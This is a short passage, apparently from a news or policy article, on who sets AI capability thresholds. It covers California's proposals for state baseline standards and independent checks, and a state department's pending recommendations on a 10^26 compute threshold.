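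Such a system depends heavily on who can change the thresholds. Companies now mostly set their own capability thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them, much as OpenAI's board once did for AGI. California's November proposals would have the state set baseline standards and require independent checks. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the 10²⁶ threshold are due by January 1, 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure. The department stopped taking public comments on the definition in June.
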